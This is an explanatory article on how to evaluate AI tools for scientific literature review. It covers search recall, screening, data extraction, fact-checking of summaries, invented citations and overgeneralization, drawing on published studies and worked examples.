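The obstacles were often ordinary problems with access and search. Articles in the American Meteorological Society's journals become free to read after a year, but the society's website blocked Claude Code's automated requests, so it found none of the 11 in the collection. The site didn't block Codex, which found eight. Google Scholar stopped Claude Code with a CAPTCHA after 15 results. Web of Science requires a subscription and searches only titles, abstracts and keywords, so it returned 11 results for the phrase, compared with 183 from Google Scholar.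 The publisher Wiley provides older articles from the journal *Weather* only as scanned images, so a text search can't find the phrase in them. Most of the gain from logging in came from Wiley's journals, where Codex went from finding 21 of 62 articles to 53, and Claude Code from 12 to 53.

The studies a tool finds therefore depend on its access as well as its model. A researcher with a university login and a patient without one can ask the same product the same question and get answers based on different studies. An evaluator should test a tool under the conditions its users will have, record which sites blocked it, and insist on a list of articles by name.

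Access doesn't explain every missed article. After login, the two agents still missed 20 and 23, and Claude Code found only 39% of the articles published before 2000, compared with 72% for Codex. The login also both opened the subscriptions and got the agents past sites that had blocked them, and the researchers couldn't separate the two effects. They ran each search once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

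The task probably makes full-text access look more important for medical questions than it is. A passing mention of a phrase may appear only in the body of an article, whereas you can usually tell from a trial's abstract that it tested a supplement against placebo, and PubMed shows abstracts for free. But a tool that has found a trial's abstract still needs the full paper to extract most of the data.

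### What the tools did with all 102 articles

Al Kalbani and colleagues next removed the access problem by giving three tools PDFs of all 102 articles. Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM (Google's tool for answering questions about uploaded documents, running Gemini 3.5) each built a database with one row per article.

All three tools recognized the 18 substantial articles, but they also labeled many of the 84 passing mentions as substantial. Claude Code mislabeled 34 (40%), NotebookLM 65 (77%) and Codex 66 (79%). Recall was perfect, but precision was between 0.21 and 0.35. The equivalent mistake in a medical review would be to count a paper as further evidence for a treatment when it only cites a trial of that treatment.

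The tools' other judgments were just as uneven. The human database recorded a feature called a prefrontal trough in seven articles. NotebookLM identified six of the seven but also reported the feature in 33 articles where the human database did not. Codex found only one of the seven but made no false reports. The tools were much more accurate at copying text than at making judgments. Every quotation in Codex's and Claude Code's databases appeared word for word in the article, as did 94 of NotebookLM's 101.

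The same tools then wrote a synthesis on ten set themes. Two of the study's authors, Schultz and Anderson-Frey, rated the text on each theme from 1 to 5 on five criteria, without knowing which tool had written it. Anderson-Frey, a storm researcher, had not worked on the original review.

| Tool | Veracity (Schultz / Anderson-Frey) | Insight (Schultz / Anderson-Frey) | Mean of all five criteria (Schultz / Anderson-Frey) |
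|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 4.3 / 3.6 | 4.2 / 2.5 | 4.32 / 2.82 |
| NotebookLM | 4.2 / 3.7 | 3.4 / 2.3 | 3.68 / 2.78 |
| Codex | 3.7 / 3.8 | 3.2 / 2.4 | 3.34 / 2.92 |

Both raters scored every synthesis higher for veracity than for insight, but they agreed on little else. Schultz rated Claude Code well ahead, while Anderson-Frey rated Codex slightly ahead, and they gave identical scores only 24% of the time. These ratings can't support a ranking of the tools, and the researchers don't offer one. They acknowledge that their prompt may have lowered the insight scores, because it included detailed penalties for unsupported statements but no request for interpretation.

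The raters' comments are more useful than their scores. All three tools overstated how far the literature agrees, and NotebookLM claimed "absolute consensus" although the prompt had forbidden such claims without evidence. One synthesis described the plume as a warm, moist layer. Several of the 102 articles do the same, but the article that first described the mechanism defined it as warm, dry air above a moist layer. An expert objected to the synthesis's description, which a check against the citations would have passed. NotebookLM used only two direct quotations in its synthesis and got both wrong. It attributed one to a published article, but the words came from a referee's comments on the manuscript.

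Claude Code cited 79 of the 102 articles, including all 18 substantial ones. Codex cited only 27, but a higher proportion of them, 13, were substantial. The tools did better when asked for research gaps. Both Codex and Claude Code proposed ideas close to those in the human review, including trajectory studies of where the air comes from.

### Screening a supplied list

The best published screening results come from otto-SR, a system developed by a team led from the University of Toronto. In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, Cao, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested it on 32,357 records from five reviews, using the original authors' decisions after full-text screening as the reference standard. Otto-SR had a sensitivity of 96.7% and a specificity of 97.9%, compared with 81.7% and 98.1% for pairs of graduate-level researchers on the same task.

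Cao and colleagues then reran a complete issue of 12 Cochrane reviews, with 146,276 records. The run took two days and, by the team's estimate, replaced about 12 work-years. The system wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review, and it found 114 eligible studies where the original reviews had 64. In the new meta-analyses, the result became statistically significant in two reviews and lost significance in one. Checking whether the pooled results change is better than any recall figure because it shows directly whether the difference in studies matters.

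A sensitivity of 96.7% and a median search recall of 17% do not contradict each other, because they measure different tasks. According to the developers' own description, otto-SR's *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, the user uploads the list of citations, and the software then screens it. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 does the screening and o3-mini-high the extraction. A study missing from the uploaded list doesn't count against the system, since it never had a chance to reject it. For a tool that does both jobs, the two rates multiply:

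$$\text{overall recall}=\text{search recall}\times\text{screening sensitivity}$$

If a search finds 17% of the eligible studies and the screener keeps 96.7% of those, the tool ends up with 16%. Even a perfect screener could only raise this to 17%. (The formula assumes that the screener does equally well on the studies that are easy and hard to find, which may not hold.)

Justin Clark of Bond University made a similar objection soon after the preprint appeared. In a news article excerpted by infoDOCKET, a library news site, Clark said that "it only does two of the big tasks of a review", leaving out the search, the assessment of bias, the analysis and the writing. Clark expected software to add studies to existing reviews automatically within a couple of years, but thought that one that could write reviews from scratch would take longer.

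Cao and colleagues have since tested risk-of-bias assessment on 345 studies and reported agreement of 0.98 with the reference for randomized trials, where 1 is perfect. The search results still come from outside the system. The original preprint abstract credited the system with "superhuman performance", as did a conference abstract by Cao in May 2026. The revised preprint abstract omits the phrase and says that two people checked all discrepancies.

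*meta-pipe* (2026), which describes a rival system, adds the objection that otto-SR's evaluation used a language model as a judge and reported no costs. It concedes, though, that otto-SR's pipeline has been demonstrated to work and meta-pipe's has not. Outsiders can't settle the matter by trying otto-SR, which was still unreleased in 2026 according to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, a page for health librarians. The page's compiler declined to assess the tool without access.

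A second large evaluation also used supplied lists. In *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?*, Kharawala, Jindal and colleagues, all of Bridge Medical Consulting in London, describe two years of blinded tests. They compared AI output with completed human reviews across 20,594 titles and abstracts and 2,066 full texts. They used GPT-4 and several smaller models for the abstracts in 2023, and GPT-4 Turbo for the full texts in 2024.

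Kharawala and colleagues' main measure is "practical sensitivity", which counts only the studies that ended up in the final synthesis. This is a step toward weighting missed studies by importance, since it leaves out those that wouldn't have affected the result. Practical sensitivity was between 89% and 98% for abstracts and at least 99% for full texts. But specificity for full texts was only 6% to 22%, so the model kept 78% to 94% of the papers it should have rejected. The team had tuned it to avoid losing studies, which meant that people still had to check nearly everything. They estimate that AI saved 2% of the time spent on full-text screening. Accuracy at that stage was still between 75% and 93%, because most of the papers were eligible.

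When no finished review exists, the reference list is harder to make. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared human screening with GPT-5.4. Its reference list came from records that at least one of four workflows had passed on to full-text assessment. A relevant study that all four rejected would not have counted as a miss, so this method can overestimate sensitivity but not underestimate it.

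### Where studies disappear between search and report

Xie, Su and colleagues (2026) tested search and selection together in *MetaSyn* but scored each separately. They turned 422 meta-analyses from Nature Portfolio journals into questions and built a shared collection of 140,585 PubMed records, which contained the studies included in the meta-analyses and plausible distractors. The results below are for 86 questions they held back for testing.

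The best search method, which Xie and colleagues had trained for this task, placed 91.7% of the included articles among its top 200 results. They then gave a language model the titles and abstracts of those 200 results and asked it for a report listing the studies it had included.

| Model or system | Share of included articles in the final list | Share of the list that was correct | Screening accuracy |
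|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 51.2% | 71.1% | 94.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 51.0% | 73.5% | 95.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.4% | 76.5% | 95.1% |
| GPT-Researcher (an agent using GPT-5.4) | 30.3% | 76.7% | 83.6% |
| Open Deep Research (an agent using GPT-5.4) | 27.2% | 75.6% | 80.5% |

The tools had most of the right studies to choose from but left out about half of them. The accuracy column doesn't show this. The average set of 200 articles contained about 17 that the review had included, so a tool that selected nothing would have been about 91% accurate.

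To check whether search was the problem, Xie and colleagues moved all the included articles to the top of GPT-5.4's list. Its recall barely changed, from 48.4% to 48.6%. They then removed the distractors, leaving only the included articles, and its recall was 48.0%. GPT-Researcher, which runs its own searches, benefited more from the improved ranking, with recall rising from 30.3% to 48.8%.

This may be partly because the models were writing reports rather than deciding whether to include each record. Given 200 abstracts, they listed an average of 10 to 13 articles, although the prompt set no limit and each question had 19.5 included articles on average. Taking the first 12 articles from the corrected ranking would have given a recall of 74.4%, so short lists can't explain the whole loss.

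Screening each record explicitly, as otto-SR does, does not always solve the problem. Xie and colleagues' system, ProtoMA, also screens before it writes, and it found 79.3% of the included articles but accepted only 49.0% of those it found. ProtoMA worked from titles and abstracts, which sometimes lack the details needed to judge eligibility, whereas otto-SR also reads full texts. ProtoMA also had to write its own eligibility criteria, but that may not matter much, since giving GPT-5.4 the original criteria changed its recall by only one percentage point.

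Xie and colleagues matched only about two-thirds of the studies in the test reviews to PubMed records, so a tool got no credit for finding the rest. The test also used a closed collection, with no paywalls or CAPTCHAs. In the weather test, the tools lost most of the articles before reading them, while in MetaSyn they lost most after reading them. A single end-to-end recall figure would not have shown this difference.

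The finished reports were also weak. They matched the direction of the original conclusion (positive, negative or mixed) for 51% to 62% of the questions, depending on the system.

### Accuracy of data extraction

Accuracy in data extraction is usually the share of data points that match the reference, but that share can be calculated from the points the tool extracted or from all the points the review needed. Suppose a paper contains 100 data points that the reviewers need, and a tool extracts 80 of them, 78 correctly. The tool is 97.5% accurate on what it extracted, but it correctly supplied only 78% of what the review needed. An evaluator should report both figures.

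Omissions are the more common problem in some tests. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok-3 and GPT-4o-mini on randomized trials in hypertension, diabetes and orthopedics. All three had high precision but poor recall, because they left out key information.

Kharawala and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern in 51,352 data points that o3-mini extracted in 2025. Median accuracy was 100% and median completeness was 92%. Completeness was lower for studies with several subgroups or dense data, and for non-significant findings. Leaving out non-significant findings is worrying because it makes treatments look better than they are.

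*Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis* (2025), a systematic review from Clark's group at Bond University, found a median extraction error of 14% across studies of earlier models, with a maximum of 31%. The models did well on details such as publication year, country and number of participants, and worse on outcomes and descriptions of the treatment. Errors in outcomes matter far more than errors in a detail such as country, because a meta-analysis pools the outcomes.

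Otto-SR extracted 4,495 data points with 93.1% accuracy, compared with 79.7% for the human researchers. Cao and colleagues had reviewers settle disagreements between the original reviews and the new extractions without knowing which was which. Otto-SR's extractions would still need checking, because a risk ratio requires four numbers, the events and the participants in each group. If each number has a 93.1% chance of being right and the errors are independent, all four will be right for only 75% of trials, compared with 40% at the human rate. Real errors tend to cluster in difficult papers, so the true shares are probably higher. An evaluator can measure them directly by counting the trials whose effect estimate is correct.

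Outside medicine, *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (Cinar, Ozkose and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately two models could extract 21 fields from 536 papers on computer simulations of COVID-19. GPT-4.1 scored 77.95% and GPT-5.0 scored 81.67%, with partial credit for incomplete answers. Accuracy on individual fields ranged from 32.4% to 100% and was lowest on the subjective ones. The human extraction had taken about a year, and each model's run cost less than $10.

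The human reviewers in that project, working in pairs, had agreed with each other only 74% of the time before a third person decided. Their disagreements suggest that some of the fields had no clear right answer. The 74% doesn't show that the models beat the humans, because it measures agreement between two people rather than agreement with a final answer. Cinar and colleagues propose comparing the two models' answers to decide what to check. If the models disagree, one of them may have invented something, and if they agree with each other but not with the reference, the error may be in the human data.

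## Checking each statement against its source

Evaluators can check extracted data cell by cell in a table. But most readers see only the prose summary, where one sentence can report a correct number but attribute it to the wrong population and overstate its certainty. To test whether a summary is faithful, evaluators split it into small statements and compare each one with the source.

### Splitting a summary into atomic facts

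*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used version of this method and tested it on biographies written by language models. It checks atomic facts, which are short statements that each carry one piece of information. Whole sentences are too coarse to check because they often contain several facts. The ChatGPT of 2023 put an average of 4.4 facts into each sentence, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones.

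For a scientific summary, the procedure has five steps:

1. Split each sentence into atomic facts.
2. Restore the context that a fact lost in the split, so that it makes sense alone. "It lowered the risk" becomes "the supplement lowered the risk of falling".
3. Find the passage in the source that bears on the fact.
4. Label the fact "supported" if the passage makes it true, "contradicted" if the passage makes it false, and "not supported" if the source does neither.
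5. Calculate the share of facts with each label.

The context in step 2 must come from the summary, not the source. If a summary omits that a trial enrolled only people over 65, an evaluator who adds this detail from the paper corrects the error before testing for it.

FActScore has no separate label for contradicted facts, but the distinction is useful in science. A contradicted fact misreports the paper, while one that is merely not supported may be true and come from the model's training. The labels give two basic measures:

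$$\text{factual precision}=\frac{\text{supported facts in the summary}}{\text{all facts in the summary}}$$

$$\text{factual recall}=\frac{\text{key facts of the source that the summary conveys}}{\text{all key facts of the source}}$$

A summary loses precision when it adds something wrong and recall when it leaves out something important. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, a paper on hospital discharge summaries, calls these errors of commission and omission. Min and colleagues measured only precision, and they acknowledge that a model can raise it by stating fewer facts. Measuring recall too guards against this, but someone must first decide which facts in the source are key, ideally before reading any of the summaries.

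### An example: "The drug cuts deaths by 20% in adults"

Suppose a trial in adults over 65 reports a risk ratio for death of 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.62 to 1.03. An AI summarizer turns this into "The drug cuts deaths by 20% in adults." (The drug and the trial are invented.)

| Atomic fact | What the paper reports | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The risk of death in the trial was lower on the drug | Risk ratio below 1 | Supported |
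| The difference was 20% | Risk ratio of 0.80 | Supported |
| The drug is known to reduce deaths | Interval from 0.62 to 1.03 | Not supported |
| The effect applies to adults in general | Participants over 65 only | Not supported |

Factual precision is 2 out of 4, or 50%. The paper doesn't contradict the third fact, because the trial's result is compatible with anything from a 38% reduction in deaths to a 3% increase. If the summary had put the difference at 30%, the paper would have contradicted it.

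For recall, an evaluator might list four key facts: the participants were over 65, the outcome was death, the risk ratio was 0.80, and the interval ran from 0.62 to 1.03. The summary includes only the outcome and the risk ratio, so its recall is also 50%. One longer sentence could score 100% on both measures: "In a trial of adults over 65, deaths were 20% lower on the drug, but the result is compatible with anything from a 38% reduction to a 3% increase."

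The precision of 50% depends on how the evaluator split the sentence. An evaluator who scores it as a single unit will give it 0%. Another might split it into "the drug cuts deaths by 20%" and "the participants were adults" and give it 100%, since a risk ratio of 0.80 is a 20% reduction and people over 65 are adults. A precision figure therefore means little without the splitting instructions.

An automatic check is likely to miss the error in "adults" for the same reason. A trial of adults over 65 is a trial of adults, but a drug that helps adults over 65 does not necessarily help adults in general. The error in "cuts" is also easy to miss, because catching it requires knowing that an interval containing 1 leaves the direction of the effect uncertain. A crude check may even flag "20%", which is correct, because a paper that reports 0.80 need not contain that figure.

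Min and colleagues assume that all facts matter equally, that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, and that the source material doesn't conflict with itself. They chose biographies, with Wikipedia as the source, because these roughly meet the assumptions, but medical literature often doesn't. Adding nine correct but minor details, such as the journal and the year, to the summary above would raise its precision from 50% to 85% with both errors still in place. Studies also conflict with each other. Trial A of the supplement supports a 40% reduction in falls and trial B doesn't, so the evaluator must decide in advance which document a statement has to match.

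### Word overlap

Older evaluations compared a summary's wording with that of an expert's reference summary and didn't check facts. They usually used a family of scores called ROUGE. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of consecutive words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order.

Suppose the reference reads "The supplement does not prevent falls in older people". A summary that drops "not" reverses the meaning but shares eight of the nine words, so it scores 0.94 out of 1 on ROUGE-1. "Taking it made little difference to how often participants fell" is a fair paraphrase but shares no words with the reference, so it scores 0.

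In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Medical Evidence Summarization*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT summarize the abstracts of about 60 Cochrane reviews in four sentences, with the authors' conclusions removed to serve as the reference. The three set-ups scored about equally on ROUGE-L and two similar metrics. But human raters found factual inconsistencies in fewer than 10% of ChatGPT's summaries when it received only the objectives and main results, and in significantly more when it received the rest of the abstract as well.

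Tang and colleagues also named the types of error they found, and two of them fit the example above. A "certainty illusion" makes the evidence sound more or less certain than it does in the source, as the word "cuts" does. An "omitted attribute" drops a detail, such as the type of dementia studied, which leads to overgeneralization, as the word "adults" does. Fabrication was rare, and the raters found none in ChatGPT's summaries, so a test that looks only for invented facts would have missed most of the errors.

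*Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations* (Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues, 2023) compared how automated metrics and people ranked six systems that summarized the studies in Cochrane reviews. The system that ROUGE ranked second came last in human preference, and the one it ranked fifth came first. The correlation between the two rankings, calculated from the published ranks, is 0.03, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. ROUGE also tended to favor systems that people rated worse on whether the population, intervention and outcome matched the review (correlation −0.66). These correlations are rough because there were only six systems, and all six are older than today's language models. But ROUGE still works by counting words, so it has the same weakness with newer summaries.

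### Entailment models

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates the probability that the first, if true, makes the second true. It also estimates the probabilities that the first contradicts the second and that it does neither. These three outcomes match the three labels for atomic facts. A small entailment model can check thousands of sentences on a laptop.

*Faithful by Design* (Williams, July 2026) tested this approach. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarized 200 trials from ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial registry, for doctors, patients and payers, producing 1,800 summaries in total. A small entailment model, DeBERTa-v3-small, compared every sentence with the registry record. One annotator also scored 51 of the summaries from 1 to 3 on six aspects of faithfulness, where 3 is fully faithful.

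The annotator's lowest average rating was 1.55, for unsupported claims, although the prompts had told the models to use only the record. The next lowest was 2.29, for the accuracy of the numbers. The entailment scores correlated modestly (0.30) with the annotator's overall ratings but almost not at all (−0.06) with the ratings for unsupported claims, so they gave no useful information about the most common problem.

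Williams argues that an invented but plausible claim can still get a normal entailment score because it doesn't contradict the record. But a good entailment model should label such a claim "neither," so the result may reflect this small model more than the method. The model also scored whole sentences instead of atomic facts. Only one person annotated the outputs, so we can't tell how far a second annotator would have agreed.

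The study also tested whether adding relevant PubMed abstracts to the prompt made the summaries more faithful. The share of sentences that passed the entailment check rose by 0.013, or about one sentence in 77. The gain is very small, and its high statistical significance is unsurprising with 1,800 pairs of summaries. It was also measured by the checker that couldn't detect unsupported claims, and no human rated the new summaries.

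### LLM judges

An LLM judge is a language model that scores another model's output. Unlike ROUGE, it doesn't need a reference summary, because it can compare the output directly with the source.

A 2025 pilot study by Vasilev, Raznitsyna and colleagues, *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach*, tested two small open models as judges, Qwen3-14b and Mistral-small-24b. Six open models summarized 30 patient records for radiologists, and experts rated the 180 summaries. In the 30 summaries by Qwen3-32B, one of the six, the experts found nine hallucinations, and both judges caught only two. In another case, a judge missed that the summary gave a body temperature of 39.0 °C where the record had 36.6 °C.

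The judge models also gave higher scores than the experts did. The experts gave Qwen3-32B's summaries an average of 3.8 out of 5 for relevance, while Mistral gave them 4.4 and the judge from the Qwen family gave them 5.0. Word-based scores were no better at finding hallucinations, and their correlations with the experts' ratings were between 0.10 and 0.19. The tests used patient records and small models that can run on a hospital's own hardware, so the results are a poor guide to how well a leading model would check a research summary.

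Larger judges have done better. In *Leveraging Hierarchical Organization for Medical Multi-document Summarization* (2025), GPT-4's factuality ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.55, while several metrics designed to measure factuality correlated only weakly. Instructions also matter. *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in health care, describes a GPT-4o judge whose average error on a scale from 0 to 3 fell from 1.20 to 0.62 after its developers added scored examples and detailed guidelines. The judge also flagged some errors that human reviewers had missed, such as the inclusion of drugs that don't treat asthma.

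When a judge and a person disagree, the judge isn't always wrong. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash look for hallucinations in news summaries that people had already labeled. Two adjudicators then reviewed cases of disagreement. When both models agreed with each other but not with the original label, the adjudicators sided with the models 71% of the time on one dataset and 87% on the other. When GPT-5 Mini alone disagreed with the label, they sided with it only 8% and 30% of the time. The adjudicators were two of the study's authors, and they saw the models' explanations before deciding, which may have swayed them.

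None of these judges is a leading model of late 2026, and current leading models may well catch more errors. An evaluator can test a judge by inserting known errors into some summaries, for example by changing a number or deleting a qualifier such as "over 65", and counting how many it catches.

### Measuring agreement between raters

Evaluators usually test automatic checkers against human experts, but experts make mistakes too. Min and colleagues rechecked 30 facts that their annotators had marked as not supported and found that three of the labels were wrong. Evaluators therefore have two people label the same facts and report how well the two agree.

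The plain percentage of agreement can mislead when nearly all the facts are supported, because two careless raters who pass almost everything will also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of facts on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

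Suppose two raters label 100 facts. Each marks 90 as supported, and they agree on 80 of these.

| | Rater B: supported | Rater B: not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: supported | 80 | 10 |
| Rater A: not supported | 10 | 0 |

The raters agree on four facts out of five, so the observed agreement is 0.80. The chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about −0.11, which means the raters agree slightly less often than expected by chance.

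Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula with a different estimate of chance agreement. For two labels it is

$$p_e=2q(1-q)$$

where $q$ is the average share of facts that the raters mark as supported. With $q$ at 0.9, chance agreement is only 0.18, and AC1 is (0.80 − 0.18)/(1 − 0.18), or about 0.76. The two measures differ most when one label dominates. If each rater had marked 50 facts as supported and they had still agreed on 80 of the 100, kappa and AC1 would both be 0.60.

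People who prefer AC1 object that kappa is unfairly low when the material contains few errors. This objection is fair if the aim is to estimate a tool's overall faithfulness, since both raters put the share of supported facts at 90%. But if the aim is to find the errors, the low kappa is justified, because the raters flagged 20 facts between them and didn't agree on any of them. The safest option is to publish the whole table, or at least to report agreement on the flagged facts separately.

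This happened in the study by Wang and colleagues. Two annotators agreed on the fluency of 87% of the summaries, with a kappa of 0.52, and on the direction of the effect in 90% of the reference summaries, with a kappa of 0.85. The raw percentages are nearly equal, but the kappas differ, probably because most summaries were fluent while the directions varied more. The same annotators agreed only 36% of the time on whether the outcomes in two summaries matched, although most disagreements were between neighboring labels such as "agree" and "partially agree".

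### Does the cited paper exist?

The references that AI summarizers attach to their statements need their own check. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, distinguishes between whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is good enough for the reader's purpose. A reviewer can check the first two using only the text of the answer and the source, but has to appraise the study to judge the third.

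Published rates of invented references vary widely. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, published in October 2026, found that 70% of ChatGPT's citations did not exist, compared with 27% of Claude's, 3% of Perplexity's and none of OpenEvidence's. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, a July 2026 study of cardiology searches, found no invented references when the tools were asked for up to ten. When they were asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented 17% of its references, all of them after the eleventh reference in a list.

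AI tools probably invent fewer references when they copy them from search results than when they write them from memory. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) checked 4,863 citations from three open models (GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4) that could search PubMed and other biomedical databases. Only 0.7% of the citations did not exist. GLM-5.1 invented citations much more often than the other two models, and most of those it invented were trial registration numbers supplied from its training.

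A failed lookup doesn't prove that a reference is fake. Jeong's first count of invented citations was more than ten times too high because the script treated temporary refusals by the databases as missing records. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) counted a dead web address as invented only if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. This method would wrongly count a page that had existed but was never archived. Across ten models and agents from 2024 and 2025, 5% to 18% of addresses were dead and 3% to 13% were probably invented. The combined rate of probably invented addresses was 10.7% for the two deep-research agents, compared with 4.8% for the models that did a simpler search.

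Medicine was one of the worse fields. In a separate set of expert questions, 17.4% of the health care links from Claude Sonnet 4.5 were dead, as were 7.1% of those from GPT-5.1 and 5.3% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro. But dead links are fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave the three models a tool for testing links, the share of dead links in their final answers fell below 1%.

A tool can also pick up a fake reference from a genuine paper. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), a team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University found that about one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that doesn't exist. In 2023 the figure was one in 2,828. A summary that repeats such a reference matches its source, so an evaluator should look up the reference as well as the paper it came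 from.

### Does the cited paper support the claim?

A reference can be real and still not support the statement it is cited for. One of the models in Jeong's study gave the efficacy of a COVID-19 vaccine as about 91% but cited an article about ophthalmology. The figure was roughly right, and the model's text named the right trial. Readers who checked only that the link worked would have missed the error.

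Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the sources that models cite for medical statements support those statements. Al Kalbani and colleagues report that between 50% and 90% of the responses from seven models were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements had no support. The failure rate is much higher for whole responses because one unsupported statement is enough to fail a response. If each statement independently has a 30% chance of being unsupported, only 17% of five-statement answers will be fully supported.

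Jeong's more recent results depend heavily on which model judged the citations and how much support it had to find. The share of genuine citations that did not support their claims was 15.9% with GLM-5.1 as the judge and 10.6% with Claude Opus 4.7. GLM-5.1 rated only 37.4% of citations as fully supporting the claim and another 46.7% as partly supporting it. An evaluator who required full support would therefore report a failure rate of 62.6% instead of 15.9%. The example about deaths shows why partial support is so common, since the paper on the drug supports only half of the sentence. Splitting claims into atomic facts before checking them should remove many of these cases.

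The two judges agreed well (kappa 0.755), but a preliminary check by non-experts gave kappas of only 0.29 and 0.51. The non-experts flagged fewer citations than the judges did. Two models that agree may share the same mistakes, so Jeong treats 15.9% as provisional until experts have checked a sample.

The largest comparison across models covers general topics, not just science. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports and used an LLM judge to check each citation. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but only 39% to 77% of the citations supported the facts attached to them. Claude Opus 4.5 did best and GPT-5 Mini did worst.

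More searching made the citations less reliable. Onweller and colleagues varied the number of tool calls, such as searches, that two models could make before they answered:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: citations that support the claim | Claude Opus 4.6: citations that support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

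The researchers suggest that the models confuse facts from different sources as the amount of material grows. The scoring may also have contributed to the decline. Their software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so a citation that supported only the last sentence could be marked wrong for three others. If more searching also led to longer passages between citations, the scoring method would account for part of the decline. Still, a deep-research report should not be trusted more than a chat answer simply because it drew on more sources.

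Any evaluator has to choose how to pair claims with citations. *Med-V1* (2026), which describes small models for checking biomedical claims, includes instructions to repeat a claim once for each of its references. This catches a bad reference among good ones, but it unfairly penalizes a sentence that needs two papers together to support it. Pairing claims with citations also misses claims that have no citation, so an evaluator should count those separately.

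The measured rate of unsupported citations can depend more on the checker than on the tool being tested. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran several checkers on the same outputs from agents that read scientific papers. The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to 18%, depending only on how strict the checker was. The checkers mostly agreed on which citations were sound, but their agreement on which ones to flag was only 0.27 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the example with two human raters, the same measure would be 0.

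Goo and colleagues conclude that rates from different papers are not comparable unless each paper names its checker and protocol. Jeong's 15.9% and Onweller and colleagues' failure rates of 23% to 61% therefore don't show that biomedical agents cite more reliably than general ones. To compare two tools, an evaluator should run the same checker with the same instructions on both, then have a person read the flagged citations and a sample of those that passed.

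## Scope, spin and plain language when one document is summarized

An AI summarizer's simplest job is to summarize one paper or finished review that the user supplies. It doesn't have to search, and the evaluator has only one source to check against. The remaining errors are mostly changes of meaning, as in "The drug cuts deaths by 20% in adults", where the number was right but "cuts" and "adults" overstated the finding. Readers may miss such errors because the broader sentence is usually easier to read.

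### Three ways to broaden a result

The largest study of this problem is by Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They looked for three shifts between an original text and its summary. These examples, slightly shortened, come from their data:

| Shift | Original abstract | AI summary |
|---|---|---|
| From a specific group to a generic claim | Among patients who had a hip or knee replaced for osteoarthritis, symptomatic blood clots within 90 days were more common on aspirin than on enoxaparin | Enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" in preventing clots after these operations (LLaMA 3.3) |
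| From the past to the present tense | Drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats per day | Drinking it "does not significantly increase" early heartbeats (ChatGPT-3.5) |
| From description to recommendation | The findings "have immediate implications for government communicators" | Government communicators "should consider using more formal communication designs" (Claude 2) |

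A generic claim describes a whole category without a quantifier such as "some" or "75%". For example, "Children like sweets" can mean some, most or all children. Changing a result from the past tense to the present extends it from the people in the study to everyone like them. A recommendation goes further, and researchers may have avoided making one because their evidence was too weak.

According to one abstract's conclusion, dulaglutide at either of two weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but did not affect their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 summarized this as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. The summary omits the doses, the placebo comparison, the 26-week period and the lack of effect on body mass index. It also adds "safe", which has no counterpart in the original conclusion.

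### How often the models did this

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. They chose four models in early 2024 and tested six newer ones in March 2025. Of the summaries, 4,300 covered 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals, and 600 covered 100 full clinical articles. Two researchers recorded whether each text contained a broad conclusion, meaning one that was generic, in the present tense or a recommendation. A third, who didn't know where each summary came from, coded 100 texts and agreed closely with the first two (kappa between 0.79 and 0.95).

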